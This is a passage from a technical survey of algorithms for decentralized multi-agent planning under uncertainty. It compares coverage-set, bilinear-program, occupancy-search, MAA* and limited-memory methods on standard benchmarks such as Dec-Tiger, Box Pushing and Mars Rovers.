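where V₁ and V₂ are the expected local rewards, p_k is the probability that rover 1's event k occurs under π₁, and x_k is the probability that rover 2's event k occurs under π₂.

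Rover 2's policy thus affects rover 1's choice only through the vector x = (x₁, x₂, …). To find rover 1's best response, the planner adds c_k · x_k to the reward for every transition in rover 1's event k and solves the resulting MDP, which Becker and colleagues call an augmented MDP.

There are infinitely many possible vectors, but only a limited number of policies are ever best responses. For a fixed policy of rover 1, the value of the augmented MDP is linear in x. With one shared site, the graph of this value is a straight line, and a policy can be a best response only if its line is the highest somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1. The coverage set consists of these policies.

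Suppose rover 1 passes three sites in a fixed order and may skip any of them. The first is worth 6 and takes the whole day. The second is worth 3.6 and takes either half the day or the whole day, with equal probability. The third takes half the day and is worth 8, but the team loses 4 if rover 2 also collects data there. If rover 2 does so with probability x, the sensible policies have these values:

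- Shared site only: 8 − 4x
- Second site, then the shared site if time remains: 3.6 + ½ · (8 − 4x) = 7.6 − 2x
- First site only: 6

The algorithm starts at the ends of the range, where it finds the policies "shared site only" at x = 0 and "first site only" at x = 1. Their lines cross at x = 0.5, so it solves the augmented MDP there and finds the remaining policy, which is worth 6.6 at that point, while the first two are worth 6. The new policy's line crosses the other two at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. No policy does better at those points, so the coverage set is complete. The algorithm can ignore all other values of x because a policy that is optimal at two points is also optimal everywhere between them.

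In the last stage, the planner computes rover 2's best response to each policy in the set and keeps the best pair. This pair is optimal because rover 1's policy in any optimal pair must be a best response to rover 2's vector, and the coverage set contains a policy that does equally well against that vector. If rover 2 has the same three options, with its own first and second sites, the best plan is for both rovers to try their second site first, which is worth 7.6 + 7.6 − 1 = 14.2. Alternating best responses could miss this plan. If the search starts with rover 1 at the shared site, rover 2's best response is to go to its first site, and the search stops at a value of 14.

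With several shared sites, the lines become planes in a higher-dimensional space, and the number of crossing points can grow exponentially with the number of sites. With more than two rovers, the number of dimensions for each rover depends only on the joint rewards it takes part in. The planner can omit the coverage set for at most one rover in each joint reward. It must then search the combinations of policies from the computed sets.

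Becker and colleagues tested the algorithm on 200 random problems with two rovers, five sites per rover and ten units of time. At each site, a rover either collected data, which took an uncertain amount of time, or moved on. If both collected data at a shared site, the team earned 1.5 times what one rover would have earned. Each rover had 50 local states and two actions, and therefore 2⁵⁰ policies, or about 10¹⁵. The coverage sets were far smaller:

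| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average size of the coverage set | Average number of MDPs solved to prove the set complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 | 282 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 | 6,549 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 | 52,468 |

The averages cover only the solved problems. Becker and colleagues abandoned any problem whose coverage set exceeded 600 policies, so the true averages for three and four sites are higher. With four shared sites, the fastest solved problem took 1.5 seconds and the slowest about four hours.

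The algorithm spent most of this time proving that no policy was missing. With four shared sites, a complete run computed 18 million crossing points on average. After the first 1,000, the algorithm had found an optimal plan for 88% of the problems and was within 1% of the optimum for the rest. But a user who stopped it at that point would not have known how good the plan was, because the algorithm does not compute an upper bound on the optimal value.

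### Bilinear programs

Petrik and Zilberstein (2014), in *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, a paper first published in 2009, supplied such a bound. They describe each agent's policy by the probability of visiting each local state and taking each action there, with the time as part of the local state. If the vectors x and y contain these probabilities for agents 1 and 2, the planner has to maximise

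r₁ · x + xᵀRy + r₂ · y,

where r₁ and r₂ list the local rewards and the matrix R lists the joint rewards. The constraints on x and y are linear and separate. They require that an agent enter each local state with the same probability as it leaves it. The program is called bilinear because fixing either vector turns it into an ordinary linear program, which computes the other agent's best response.

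Their algorithm also collects best responses, but uses bounds to choose more carefully where to look for them. The value of the best response is the maximum of linear functions of the partner's vector, so it is convex. A straight line between two points where the planner has computed this value therefore gives an upper bound between them, and the policies found so far give a lower bound. The planner next solves the MDP at the point where the two bounds are furthest apart.

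In the example with three sites, the best response is worth 8 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 1. At x = 0.5 the upper bound is therefore 7, while the two known policies are each worth 6. This is the largest gap, so the planner solves the MDP there and finds the third policy, worth 6.6. The largest remaining gap is 0.24, at x = 0.2 and x = 0.8. Solving three MDPs is therefore enough to guarantee that the planner's best plan is at most 0.24 below the optimum.

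Petrik and Zilberstein also reduce the number of dimensions automatically. Their test problems had two rovers, six sites and 15 units of time, so describing one rover's behaviour directly took 6 × 15 × 2 = 180 numbers. They use a standard matrix decomposition of R to find which combinations of these numbers affect the joint reward. With five shared sites, only five combinations mattered, one for each shared site, because the joint reward depended on whether a rover performed an experiment and not on when. Becker and colleagues had achieved the same reduction by defining suitable events by hand.

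The new algorithm solved all 200 test problems with four shared sites in less than a second on average. Petrik and Zilberstein describe it as about 10,000 times as fast as the coverage set algorithm, but they didn't run the two algorithms on the same problems. The factor matches the ratio of the older algorithm's longest run, about 14,400 seconds, to the new one's average. The older algorithm's fastest run took only 1.5 seconds, and the two papers used different computers, so the exact factor means little. The improvement was still clearly large, since the new algorithm solved every problem and the older one only 76%.

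CPLEX, a commercial optimiser, solved none of the same planning problems within 30 minutes when they were formulated as mixed-integer programs. It did not exploit the small number of interactions between the rovers, and its failure shows how much the structure of the reward matters.

Both methods scale exponentially with the number of dimensions. In the meeting task, the reward depends on whether both robots are in the same cell at the same time, so each combination of cell and step needs its own dimension. The 3 × 3 grid with five decisions therefore has about 36 dimensions, compared with four or five in the rover tests.

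### Markov policy search

Dibangoye and colleagues took a different approach in 2012 that does not require joint rewards to be rare. Their algorithm, Markov policy search, builds the joint plan one step at a time, starting from the first decision. It treats the state occupancy η, the probability distribution over global states, as the state of a new planning problem. An action in this problem is a pair of rules σ, which tells each agent what to do in each of its local states at that step. The Bellman recursion becomes

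V_t(η) = max over σ of { Σ_s η(s) · r(s, σ(s)) + V_{t+1}(η′) },

where η′ is the occupancy that follows from η and σ. Since η′ is certain, the problem amounts to finding the most rewarding path through a tree whose branches are pairs of rules.

The tree is far too large to search completely, so the algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each occupancy it visits. The initial upper bound comes from a version of the problem where every agent sees the global state. Dynamic programming solves this version quickly, and its optimal value is at least as high as the original problem's because agents that see the global state can still follow local-state policies. The initial lower bound is the value of an arbitrary plan.

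The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

1. At the current occupancy, choose the pair of rules with the highest upper bound.
2. Replace the occupancy's upper bound with the bound for that pair.
3. Calculate the next occupancy and continue from there until the last decision.
4. Evaluate the complete plan, and raise the lower bound if the plan is better than the best one so far.

The search ends when the two bounds at the starting occupancy are close enough. If the user stops the search earlier, the gap between the bounds shows how far the plan can be from the optimum.

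In the example with two private bits, agents that see both bits always succeed, so the first upper bound at the decision is 1. The best pair of local rules succeeds with probability 3/4. Once the algorithm finds this pair, it lowers the bound to 3/4, which makes any earlier plan less attractive if it looked good only because success was treated as certain.

Choosing the pair of rules is the hardest step. On the 3 × 3 grid there are 5¹⁸ pairs, so Dibangoye and colleagues formulate the choice as a constraint optimisation problem. It has 18 variables, one for each local state of each agent, and each variable's value is the action to take in that state. Each global state has a term that scores the two actions taken in it. The score is the immediate reward plus the fully observed value of what follows, weighted by the probability of the state. The solver looks for the assignment with the highest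 total. A further term corrects the score of each pair of rules that the search has already tried, because the algorithm has a better estimate for those.

General-purpose solvers can often discard large groups of assignments at once, but they aren't guaranteed to. With one decision left, finding the best assignment is the NP-hard team problem from the complexity proofs. Markov policy search may have to solve such a problem at every occupancy it visits, and the number of occupancies can grow exponentially with the horizon.

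### Comparisons with planners that search histories

Dibangoye and colleagues compared their algorithm with the bilinear program and with two exact planners for general Dec-POMDPs, GMAA*-ICE and incremental policy generation, both of which search own-history policies. The table gives times in seconds for the meeting task on the 3 × 3 grid. A dash means the paper reports no solution.

| Horizon | Markov policy search | GMAA*-ICE | Incremental policy generation | Bilinear program |
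|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.030 | under 0.01 | 5 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.02 | 17 | 34.7 |
| 4 | 0.114 | 0.37 | 54 | 192.8 |
| 5 | 0.131 | 4.38 | 600 | 571.2 |
| 6 | 0.159 | – | – | 1,160.6 |
| 10 | 0.309 | – | – | 3,938.5 |
| 100 | 13.12 | – | – | – |
| 1,000 | 33.59 | – | – | – |

At horizon 5, Markov policy search was about 33 times as fast as GMAA*-ICE and more than 4,000 times as fast as the other two. From horizon 3 to horizon 5, the running time of GMAA*-ICE grew more than 200-fold, while that of Markov policy search grew by about a fifth. This fits the faster growth of history tables compared with local-state tables.

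The planners ran on different computers. Dibangoye and colleagues ran their own algorithm on a 2.4 GHz dual-core machine and the bilinear program on a 2.8 GHz quad-core machine with a three-hour limit, and they took the other two sets of results from runs elsewhere. They expected the hardware difference to be a small constant factor. Such a factor could change the ratio of 33 considerably but could not explain why one planner's time rises steeply with the horizon and another's hardly rises at all.

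Searching local-state policies was not always faster. GMAA*-ICE was faster at horizons 2 and 3 on the small grid, and at horizon 2 on two robot navigation tasks, although the paper says that Markov policy search did better on all benchmarks. At horizon 5, GMAA*-ICE was about 130 times as fast as the bilinear program, even though the bilinear program searches only local-state policies. At short horizons, the search method affected speed more than the kind of policy did. The bilinear program tested was a general version based on alternating best responses. Dibangoye and colleagues acknowledge that more specialised versions are faster, but expected them to be at most ten times as fast.

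No experiment compared the same search method over histories and over local states, so the results can't show how much of the speed came from the smaller set of policies and how much from the bounds and the constraint solver.

Markov policy search also solved much larger problems. On an 8 × 8 grid with 4,096 global states, it planned 100 decisions in 214.73 seconds, while GMAA*-ICE planned at most five. On two navigation tasks with 7,225 and 8,100 global states, it took about 21 minutes to plan 100 decisions.

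The long horizons are less demanding than they look, however. On the 8 × 8 grid, the optimal value is 3.68 for ten decisions, 13.68 for 20 and 93.68 for 100, so every decision after the tenth adds exactly 1. By then the robots have almost certainly met and only need to stay where they are. The value of the fully observed problem also increases by 1 per step from that point, so the upper bound is already exact. A task that required the agents to keep coordinating on new information would be a harder test of planning over long horizons.

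All the benchmarks satisfy the independence conditions by construction. One way to guarantee them is to give every agent its own copy of a single MDP, as *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (2025) does. GMAA*-ICE and incremental policy generation don't need these conditions, so the comparison measures how much time a planner can save by assuming them. It does not measure how much reward a team would lose if the assumption were wrong, for example because two robots could get in each other's way.

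### More than two agents

Dibangoye and colleagues then tested larger teams on random problems based on a recycling robot, which must choose when to search for cans and when to recharge. They drew random rewards for combinations of the robots' states and actions, so the total reward did not split into parts for smaller groups. With ten decisions, Markov policy search solved problems with six agents in about 5,000 seconds. Ten agents took about 40,000 seconds, or 11 hours, on a more powerful computer. Adding more joint rewards made little difference to the running time, whereas the coverage set algorithm and the bilinear program rely on there being few.

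The recycling robot is an unusually small model, with two local states and three actions. Ten such robots have 1,024 global states and 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combinations of rules per step. Ten robots on a 3 × 3 grid would have about 3.5 billion global states and 5⁹⁰, or about 10⁶³, combinations of rules per step. The experiment shows that planning for ten agents is feasible when each has very few local states, but gives little evidence about ten agents in a larger environment.

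For two recycling robots, there are only 81 pairs of rules per step, and a version of the algorithm that tried them all took 1.44 seconds for 1,000 decisions, compared with 5.37 seconds for the version with a constraint solver. The version that tried every pair ran out of memory on all the large tasks.

### Bounds that carry over to new occupancies

The original algorithm improves its bounds only at the occupancies it visits, so if two plans lead to slightly different occupancies, it has to improve the bounds for each separately. *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs* (Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues, 2013) removed this limitation by proving that the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the occupancy.

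The reason is that any fixed sequence of rules has an expected reward v(s) from each global state s, so its value at occupancy η is Σ_s η(s) · v(s), which is linear in η. The optimal value is the maximum over finitely many such sequences. In the example with two bits, the plan in which both agents always choose 0 fails only if both bits are 1, so it is worth 3/4 when that has probability 1/4. At an occupancy where both bits are 1 with probability 1/10, the same plan is worth 0.9, so the optimal value there is at least 0.9, and finding this bound takes no further search. Convexity also gives upper bounds at new occupancies by interpolation between known ones, as in the bilinear method.

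For tasks with 100 decisions and a permitted error of 0.1, the paper reports these times in seconds:

| Task | Global states | Original search | Improved search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, 2 × 2 grid | 16 | 346.9 | 80.7 |
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 2,212.7 | 208 |
| Meeting, 8 × 8 grid | 4,096 | 214.73 | 25.4 |
| Navigation, MIT | 8,100 | 1,236.11 | 242.04 |
| Navigation, ISR | 8,100 | 1,294.28 | 335.56 |
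| Navigation, Pentagon | 9,801 | 1,033.70 | 198.5 |

Three rows conflict with the 2012 paper, which lists the MIT task with 7,225 global states, not 8,100. For the 3 × 3 grid, that paper reports that the original search took 13.12 seconds on a computer with the same specification. If that time is correct, the improved search was slower on this task, not ten times as fast. The Pentagon row repeats the value and time that the 2012 paper reported for 50 decisions, not 100. On the 8 × 8 grid and the other two navigation tasks, the times for the original search agree with those in the 2012 paper, and the improved search was about four to eight times as fast.

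The number of global states was a poor guide to difficulty. Both versions took longer on the 2 × 2 grid than on the 8 × 8 grid, which has 256 times as many states. The worst-case bounds on running time grow with the number of states, but the actual time also depends on how quickly the search's upper and lower bounds meet.

Dibangoye and colleagues introduced another algorithm for runs without a fixed end, in which each reward counts for 90% as much as one a step earlier. It represents the plan as a graph, which may contain cycles. Each node contains one rule per agent and leads to a single next node. For example, the plan for a camera that has to follow a robot patrolling between two cells needs only two nodes, which alternate for ever.

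On the 3 × 3 grid, this algorithm found a two-node plan worth 5.818 in 45 seconds. The improved search found a plan worth 5.802 in 2 seconds, but needed 88 steps to describe it. Peri, an approximate method for general Dec-POMDPs, reached only 4.64 after 9,714 seconds, probably on a different computer. Unlike the comparisons between exact planners, this one shows a difference in plan quality as well as speed.

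The new algorithms also handled random recycling problems with up to 14 agents. They took less than a day on average for the largest teams, compared with almost three days for the original search. Running time still grew exponentially with the number of agents, and the agents were the same two-state robots as before.

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues later extended the occupancy approach from independent Dec-MDPs to general Dec-POMDPs in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*. In *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024) then reduced the computation needed for each planning step in these general problems by choosing the agents' rules in sequence.

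In *Exploiting Separability in Multiagent Planning with Continuous-State MDPs*, Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2014) planned for larger teams by using the fact that agents in a sensor network often share rewards only with a few neighbours. They proved that the value of a joint policy is then a sum of terms, one for each group of agents that share a reward. Each term depends only on the probabilities of that group's states and histories, so the planner can evaluate it without a distribution over the whole system. This let them find optimal plans for up to 15 agents. These agents may not see their local states, so their policies can depend on histories, and the worst-case number of search rounds is doubly exponential in the horizon.

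## Experiments with planners that search histories or limited memory

When agents can affect one another's movements, or cannot see their own local states, the best policy that bases each agent's actions only on its local state may not be optimal overall. Exact planners for general Dec-POMDPs instead search policies over histories, and merge as many histories as they can. Other planners limit in advance what each agent can remember, which keeps the policy tables short but may exclude the best policy.

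Dec-Tiger, the task with two doors, shows how both approaches work. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure behind the other. When both agents listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. As soon as anyone opens a door, the task starts again with the tiger behind a random door, and the observations from that step contain no information. The team receives these rewards:

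| | Agent 2 listens | Agent 2 opens treasure door | Agent 2 opens tiger door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 listens | −2 | 9 | −101 |
| Agent 1 opens treasure door | 9 | 20 | −100 |
| Agent 1 opens tiger door | −101 | −100 | −50 |

One sensible plan repeats a cycle of three steps, in which both agents listen at the first two. At the third, an agent that has heard the tiger on the same side both times opens the other door, and an agent that has heard it once on each side listens again. Each agent therefore opens the treasure door with probability 0.7225, opens the tiger door with probability 0.0225 and listens with probability 0.255. The third step is worth 9.19 on average and the first two steps are worth −4 in total, so the cycle is worth 9.19 − 4 = 5.19.

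### State occupancy over joint histories

Markov policy search plans with a probability distribution over global states. A general Dec-POMDP requires more information, because the agents' next rules take histories as input. Dibangoye and colleagues (2016) therefore extend the occupancy to η_t(s, h₁, h₂), the probability that the system is in state s, agent 1 has history h₁ and agent 2 has history h₂. The machine in the NEXP upper bound computes the same probabilities to evaluate its guess, and the planner updates them with the same formula. As before, the planner controls a deterministic process, and the optimal value is a piecewise linear and convex function of the occupancy. A search with upper and lower bounds therefore still works in principle, but the occupancy can become very large. After both agents in Dec-Tiger have listened ten times, each has one of 1,024 histories, and the occupancy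 has 1,024 × 1,024 × 2 = 2,097,152 entries.

Many of these histories are interchangeable. The planner can merge two histories h₁ and h₁′ of agent 1 if they lead to the same predictions about everything else:

Pr(s, h₂ | h₁) = Pr(s, h₂ | h₁′) for every state s and every history h₂ of agent 2.

Any action best after h₁ is then also best after h₁′, so merging does not lower the optimal value. In Dec-Tiger, the order of the sounds does not matter while both agents only listen. After ten steps, each agent needs only the number of times it heard the tiger on the left, which leaves 11 cases per agent instead of 1,024 and reduces the occupancy to 242 entries. If agent 2 opens a door at the first step while agent 1 listens, nothing either agent has observed matters afterwards. The occupancy then shrinks from eight entries of 0.125 to two entries of 0.5, one for each position of the tiger.

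Checking this condition is slow because it requires comparing long lists of probabilities. The planner of Dibangoye and colleagues, feature-based heuristic search value iteration (FB-HSVI), can use a stricter but faster test. It finds a number m such that any two histories with the same last m actions and observations satisfy the condition, and merges only histories that match in this way. Different occupancies lead to different groupings, so the planner must translate its bounds from one grouping to another. Dibangoye and colleagues prove that the translated bounds remain valid and that the search finds an optimal policy and ends in finite time.

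Merging helps only when the problem has suitable structure. Even then, the planner must choose actions for all the agents' remaining cases at once. In their paper on structural results, Dibangoye and colleagues identify this choice as the main reason the occupancy approach is still intractable in general.

### Building a policy one history at a time

Szer and Charpillet (2012; first published 2005) introduced multi-agent A* (MAA*), the first heuristic search guaranteed to find an optimal policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP. The search starts from an empty policy and extends it step by step. For each partial policy, it adds the expected reward of the steps already planned to an optimistic estimate of the reward from the remaining steps, and it always extends the partial policy with the highest total. The first complete policy to have the highest total is optimal, because even optimistic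 estimates of the alternatives are no higher.

The original version adds every agent's decision rule for a step at once. At the fourth decision in Dec-Tiger, each of the two agents has eight possible observation histories and three actions, so a partial policy has 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, extensions. At the fifth decision, it has 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

"Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*" (Koops, Junges and Jansen, 2024) builds on RS-MAA*, an exact planner that Koops and co-authors published in 2023. RS-MAA* assigns an action to one history at a time, so each partial policy in Dec-Tiger has only three extensions. The search tree becomes deeper, but the planner can abandon a poor action before choosing the other 15. Peralez and colleagues use a related idea in occupancy methods and prove that choosing the agents' rules in sequence loses no value.

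The optimistic estimates affect how much of the tree the search can skip. The simplest estimate assumes that the agents will see the global state at every later step. A tighter one assumes that they will share their observations, but it takes longer to compute. RS-MAA* computes its estimates by solving smaller planning problems in which the agents learn the joint observation only once. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) extends this planner to teams whose communication works only some of the time, by tracking which histories the agents have shared.

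Even with these improvements, exact planning reaches only short horizons on most standard problems. In tests by Koops and colleagues, RS-MAA* started with a good policy and had to prove that no other was better. For Dec-Tiger, this took 5 seconds with 9 decisions, 349 with 10 and 453 with 12. The three-step cycle is optimal for 6, 9 and 12 decisions, where its values are 10.38, 15.57 and 20.76. On Grid, where each robot has only two possible observations, RS-MAA* took about 43 seconds with 6 decisions and ran out of its 16 GB of memory with 7.

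### Longer horizons with a short window

Koops and colleagues gave up the guarantee of an optimal policy in order to plan for more decisions. In their planner PF-MAA*, an agent's action depends only on the time and its last k observations, usually two or three. The search also discards partial policies that have fallen too far behind, so it extends at most L partial policies per decision. At the highest setting, L = 10,000, a search over 100 decisions extends at most a million partial policies and always ends with a complete policy.

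The planner merges windows that lead to the same predictions. For policies with ten decisions and a window of three observations, the largest number of cases that an agent had to distinguish at any one step was as follows:

| Task | All windows | Windows that can occur | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 729 | 111 | 9 |
| Recycling robots | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Box Pushing | 125 | 30 | 30 |
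| Mars Rovers | 512 | 38 | 34 |
| Dec-Tiger | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The nine remaining cases in the meeting task match the nine cells of the grid, and the two for the recycling robots match their two local states. PF-MAA* arrives at tables of the same size by comparing probabilities, without using the theorem that local states are enough when transitions and observations are independent. On the meeting task, merging made the planner eight times as fast as only leaving out impossible windows. On Dec-Tiger, merging reduced nothing and made the planner about 50% slower. The order of the sounds matters there because it determines which observation leaves the window next.

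Koops and colleagues also developed TR-MAA*, a planner that computes upper bounds. It assumes that the agents learn the global state every few steps, so it never has to consider long histories. Together, the two planners bound how far a policy can be from the optimum, even where exact planning is infeasible.

The next table compares the policies that FB-HSVI and PF-MAA* found. The times are the totals for three slower configurations of PF-MAA*, and the upper bounds are the lowest known to Koops and colleagues. A dash means the paper reports no value.

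| Task | Decisions | FB-HSVI | PF-MAA* | Time for PF-MAA* (seconds) | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | 10 | 15.18 | 15.18 | 18 | 15.18 |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.90 | 170.91 | 123 | 206.44 |
| Box Pushing | 10 | 223.74 | 224.28 | 19 | 224.51 |
| Box Pushing | 50 | 1,134.70 | 1,209.80 | 143 | 1,218.39 |
| Box Pushing | 100 | – | 2,433.51 | 401 | 2,453.43 |
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 94.24 | 94.35 | 1,356 | 94.38 |
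| Mars Rovers | 100 | 249.92 | 234.06 | 1,289 | 265.73 |

With 100 decisions, PF-MAA* comes within 1% of the optimum on Box Pushing and even closer on the meeting task. The meeting task hardly needs the general method, because the planner found a policy with a value of 94.32 in two seconds using a window of one observation, which here amounts to a local-state policy.

Koops and colleagues had no working copy of FB-HSVI, so they copied its values from the FB-HSVI paper, and the table does not compare speeds. They also found that some of the upper bounds published for FB-HSVI cannot be right. For Box Pushing with ten decisions, for example, the published bound is 223.75, but PF-MAA* found a policy worth 224.28.

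For 100 decisions of Dec-Tiger, the best policy in the table is less than 1% better than repeating the three-step cycle 33 times and then listening once. That simple policy is worth 33 × 5.19 − 2, or 169.30 if the cycle's value is not rounded to 5.19, and the upper bound is about 20% above this. A window of two observations is enough to follow the cycle, and with that window PF-MAA* found a policy worth exactly 169.30. With a window of one observation it reached only −198.68, hardly better than listening 100 times.

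PF-MAA* also has the weakness of looking only a few steps ahead. On Grid with 50 decisions, it found a policy with a value of 37.46, while an older genetic algorithm had found one with a value of 40.49. Koops and colleagues explain that the best long-run policies for this task require actions that look poor in the short run.

### A few memory states

A window has to drop old observations even if they are important. An agent that sees a warning light once and must react ten steps later needs a window of at least ten observations, although a single bit of memory would do. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, let the planner decide what each agent remembers. Agent i has a small set Zᵢ of memory states, and its rule at step t maps its current observation and memory state to an action and a new memory state:

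(oᵢ, zᵢ) → (aᵢ, zᵢ′).

With two memory states, an agent's policy in Dec-Tiger needs at most four entries per step, or 400 for 100 decisions, whereas a complete policy over the agent's own histories would need about 10³⁰. The planner can evaluate a pair of limited-memory policies exactly because the global state, the observations and the memory states together form a Markov chain.

Finding the best pair is still hard. For a fixed number of agents and a horizon smaller than the number of states, deciding whether such policies can achieve at least a given value is NP-complete, by the same argument as for local-state policies.

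RS-CPI, the method of Sinha and colleagues, repeatedly improves the rules of one agent at one step while holding all other rules fixed. It computes the best replacement from the probability of each situation and the expected later reward. It works backwards from the last step and then starts again. Each pass takes polynomial time for a fixed number of agents, but the convergence theorem does not give a polynomial limit on the number of passes.

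Replacing rules one at a time, like alternating best responses, can stop at a poor local optimum. In a one-decision example by Sinha and colleagues, the team earns 2 if both agents choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they choose differently. If the search starts with each agent choosing A with probability 0.9, A is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 to agent 1 and B is worth −8.4, so agent 1 switches to always choosing A. Agent 2 then does the same, and the search stops at a value of 2.

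RS-CPI avoids this by exaggerating the importance of high rewards at first. It replaces the expected reward E[X] with

(1/λ) · log E[exp(λX)],

where a larger λ gives more weight to good outcomes. With λ = 1, A is worth about 1.9 to agent 1 and B about 3.7. Agent 1 therefore chooses B, agent 2 follows, and the team earns 6. The method then gradually lowers λ to zero, so that it ends up maximising the ordinary expected reward. It also mixes each new rule with the old one instead of replacing it completely. Otherwise the policies would become deterministic after one pass, and some situations would never occur, leaving the method no way to improve the rules for them.

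On Box Pushing with 100 decisions, the full method scored 2,352, while versions without one or both of its two features scored between 598 and 771. In Dec-Tiger, the agents only ever listened when the method ran without the mixing.

The guarantee of a local optimum is weak. When the planner stops, no agent can improve the result by changing its rule at one step, but changing two rules together might still help. For example, memory is useful only if one rule stores an observation and a later rule reads it. If neither rule does this, changing just one of them gains nothing.

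### What happens as memory grows

Sinha and colleagues tested two-agent problems, tuned λ and the mixing rate for each task, and reported the best of five runs. With two memory states, RS-CPI matched the best known policy for the recycling robots with 100 decisions. For ten decisions it scored 223.78 on Box Pushing, close to the 224.28 of PF-MAA*, and 13.76 on Dec-Tiger, compared with an optimum of 15.18. PF-MAA* and FB-HSVI generally took less time. The results for 100 decisions were:

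| Task | One memory state | Two | Three | Four | Better of FB-HSVI and PF-MAA* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-Tiger | −123.01 | 120.30 | 145.14 | 152.04 | 170.91 |
| Box Pushing | 2,228.57 | 2,352.18 | 2,410.70 | 2,421.33 | 2,433.51 |
| Mars Rovers | 252.63 | 251.95 | 253.93 | – | 249.92 |

An agent with one memory state has no memory, so it acts only on its current observation and the time. The paper's main comparison lists the Mars Rovers score of 252.63 under two memory states, but its comparison of memory sizes lists it under one.

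Agents need memory on Dec-Tiger, but the search causes the shortfall with two memory states. The three-step cycle needs only two memory states per agent, because an agent can store the first sound and compare it with the second. A policy worth 169.30 was therefore available, but RS-CPI reached only 120.30 with two memory states and 152.04 with four. The Mars Rovers scores also point to the search, since they fall slightly from one memory state to two, although any policy possible with one state is also possible with two. More memory can still help when the search succeeds. For Dec-Tiger with 20 decisions, a run with more than two memory states reached 31.58, compared with 29.12 for PF-MAA*.

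Agents without memory do surprisingly well on the other two tasks. In Box Pushing, each robot can push a small box alone, but the large box, which earns more, needs both robots. A robot sees only what is directly in front of it. In the policy that Sinha and colleagues describe, both robots move forward, turn when they see each other, and push when they see the large box. If one robot's first move fails, it still sees an empty space at the next step, which shows that the move failed, so it turns towards its small box and pushes that instead. On Mars Rovers, each rover sees its position and whether a rover has done an experiment there, so it doesn't have to remember this.

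Sinha and colleagues chose Box Pushing and Mars Rovers because these problems have the largest spaces of policies based on an agent's own history in the benchmark collection, and concluded that the size of this space is a poor measure of difficulty. The horizon can also be misleading, because Box Pushing restarts after a successful push and Dec-Tiger restarts after an agent opens a door. A run of 100 decisions then consists of many short episodes, and an agent's observations from earlier episodes are no longer useful.

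The good results are therefore compatible with the NEXP-completeness proofs, which concern the worst case. In the tiling problem, an agent may need every bit it has received to choose the right tile. The standard tasks have no comparable memory requirement, and Sinha and colleagues call for benchmarks in which agents need memory to perform well.

Restricting memory can also cost a team almost the entire reward. Suppose an agent sees ten random bits, one per step, followed by a blank observation, and the team earns 1 if the agent then repeats all ten in order. An agent that remembers its full history can always succeed. An agent with m memory states can produce at most m different answers, so it succeeds with probability at most m/1,024. With two memory states that is about 0.2%, and certain success requires 1,024. An upper bound on the value of all policies, such as one from TR-MAA*, can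 reveal such a gap, but convergence to a local optimum cannot.

### Counting interchangeable agents

Short windows and small memories slow the growth in the number of joint policies as the horizon lengthens, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of agents. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) addresses this growth for teams that consist of a few groups of interchangeable agents. Agents in a group must have the same possible actions and observations, and swapping the actions or observations of two members must not change any reward, transition probability or observation probability.

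For such a group, the model only needs to record how many agents take each action. If eight of 12 agents choose action a and four choose b, all 495 ways to assign the actions have the same effect. An earlier method by Braun and co-authors counted both actions and observations in this way. This made the model's size and the time to evaluate a policy polynomial in the number of agents, but it increased the number of policies. With 12 agents, two actions and two observations, there are 13 possible action counts and 13 possible observation counts. A group policy for two decisions then has 14 entries with 13 options each, so there are 13¹⁴, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, group policies. The original problem has only 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint policies.

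Karabulut and Braun instead count how many agents follow each individual policy. With two decisions, each agent has eight policies, and there are only 50,388 ways to divide 12 agents among them. For 24 agents there are about 2.6 million ways, compared with 8²⁴ (about 5 × 10²¹) separate joint policies. They combine these counts with a dynamic programme that builds policies backwards from the last decision and discards those that are never better than the alternatives.

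Counting removes the exponential growth with the number of agents if the number of groups is fixed, but it does not remove the growth with the horizon. With three decisions instead of two, each agent has 128 possible policies, and there are about 7 × 10¹⁶ ways to divide 12 agents among them.

The symmetry condition is also strict. The agents in Dec-Tiger satisfy it because it makes no difference which of them opens a door and which listens. Even identically built robots on a grid do not satisfy it, because the state records where each robot is. If one is in the west and another in the east, it matters which of them moves.

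## Experiments on whether learning agents need their histories

Planners start from a complete description of the task, whereas agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) improve their policies by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The standard test tasks are Dec-POMDPs, so an agent may in principle need its whole history to act well. Several experiments have tested whether trained agents do better with memory.

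### What agents see during training and afterwards

A learned policy is usually a neural network. A feed-forward network computes each action from the latest observation alone, so it has no memory. A recurrent network also passes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. This gives the agent a fixed-size memory, similar to the memory states in limited-memory planning, except that training determines what it stores.

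Many methods train two kinds of network. An actor chooses an agent's actions, and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. These estimates determine which actions training makes more likely. Only the actor is needed after training, so the critic can use information that the agents will never have when they act, such as the global state or every agent's history. This is called centralised training with decentralised execution. Planning for a Dec-POMDP is centralised in the same way.

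Two common methods, independent PPO (IPPO) and multi-agent PPO (MAPPO), differ mainly in the critic's input. Each agent's critic in IPPO uses only that agent's information, while the critic in MAPPO uses information about the whole team. Both methods limit how much one update can change a policy.

### Comparing agents with and without memory
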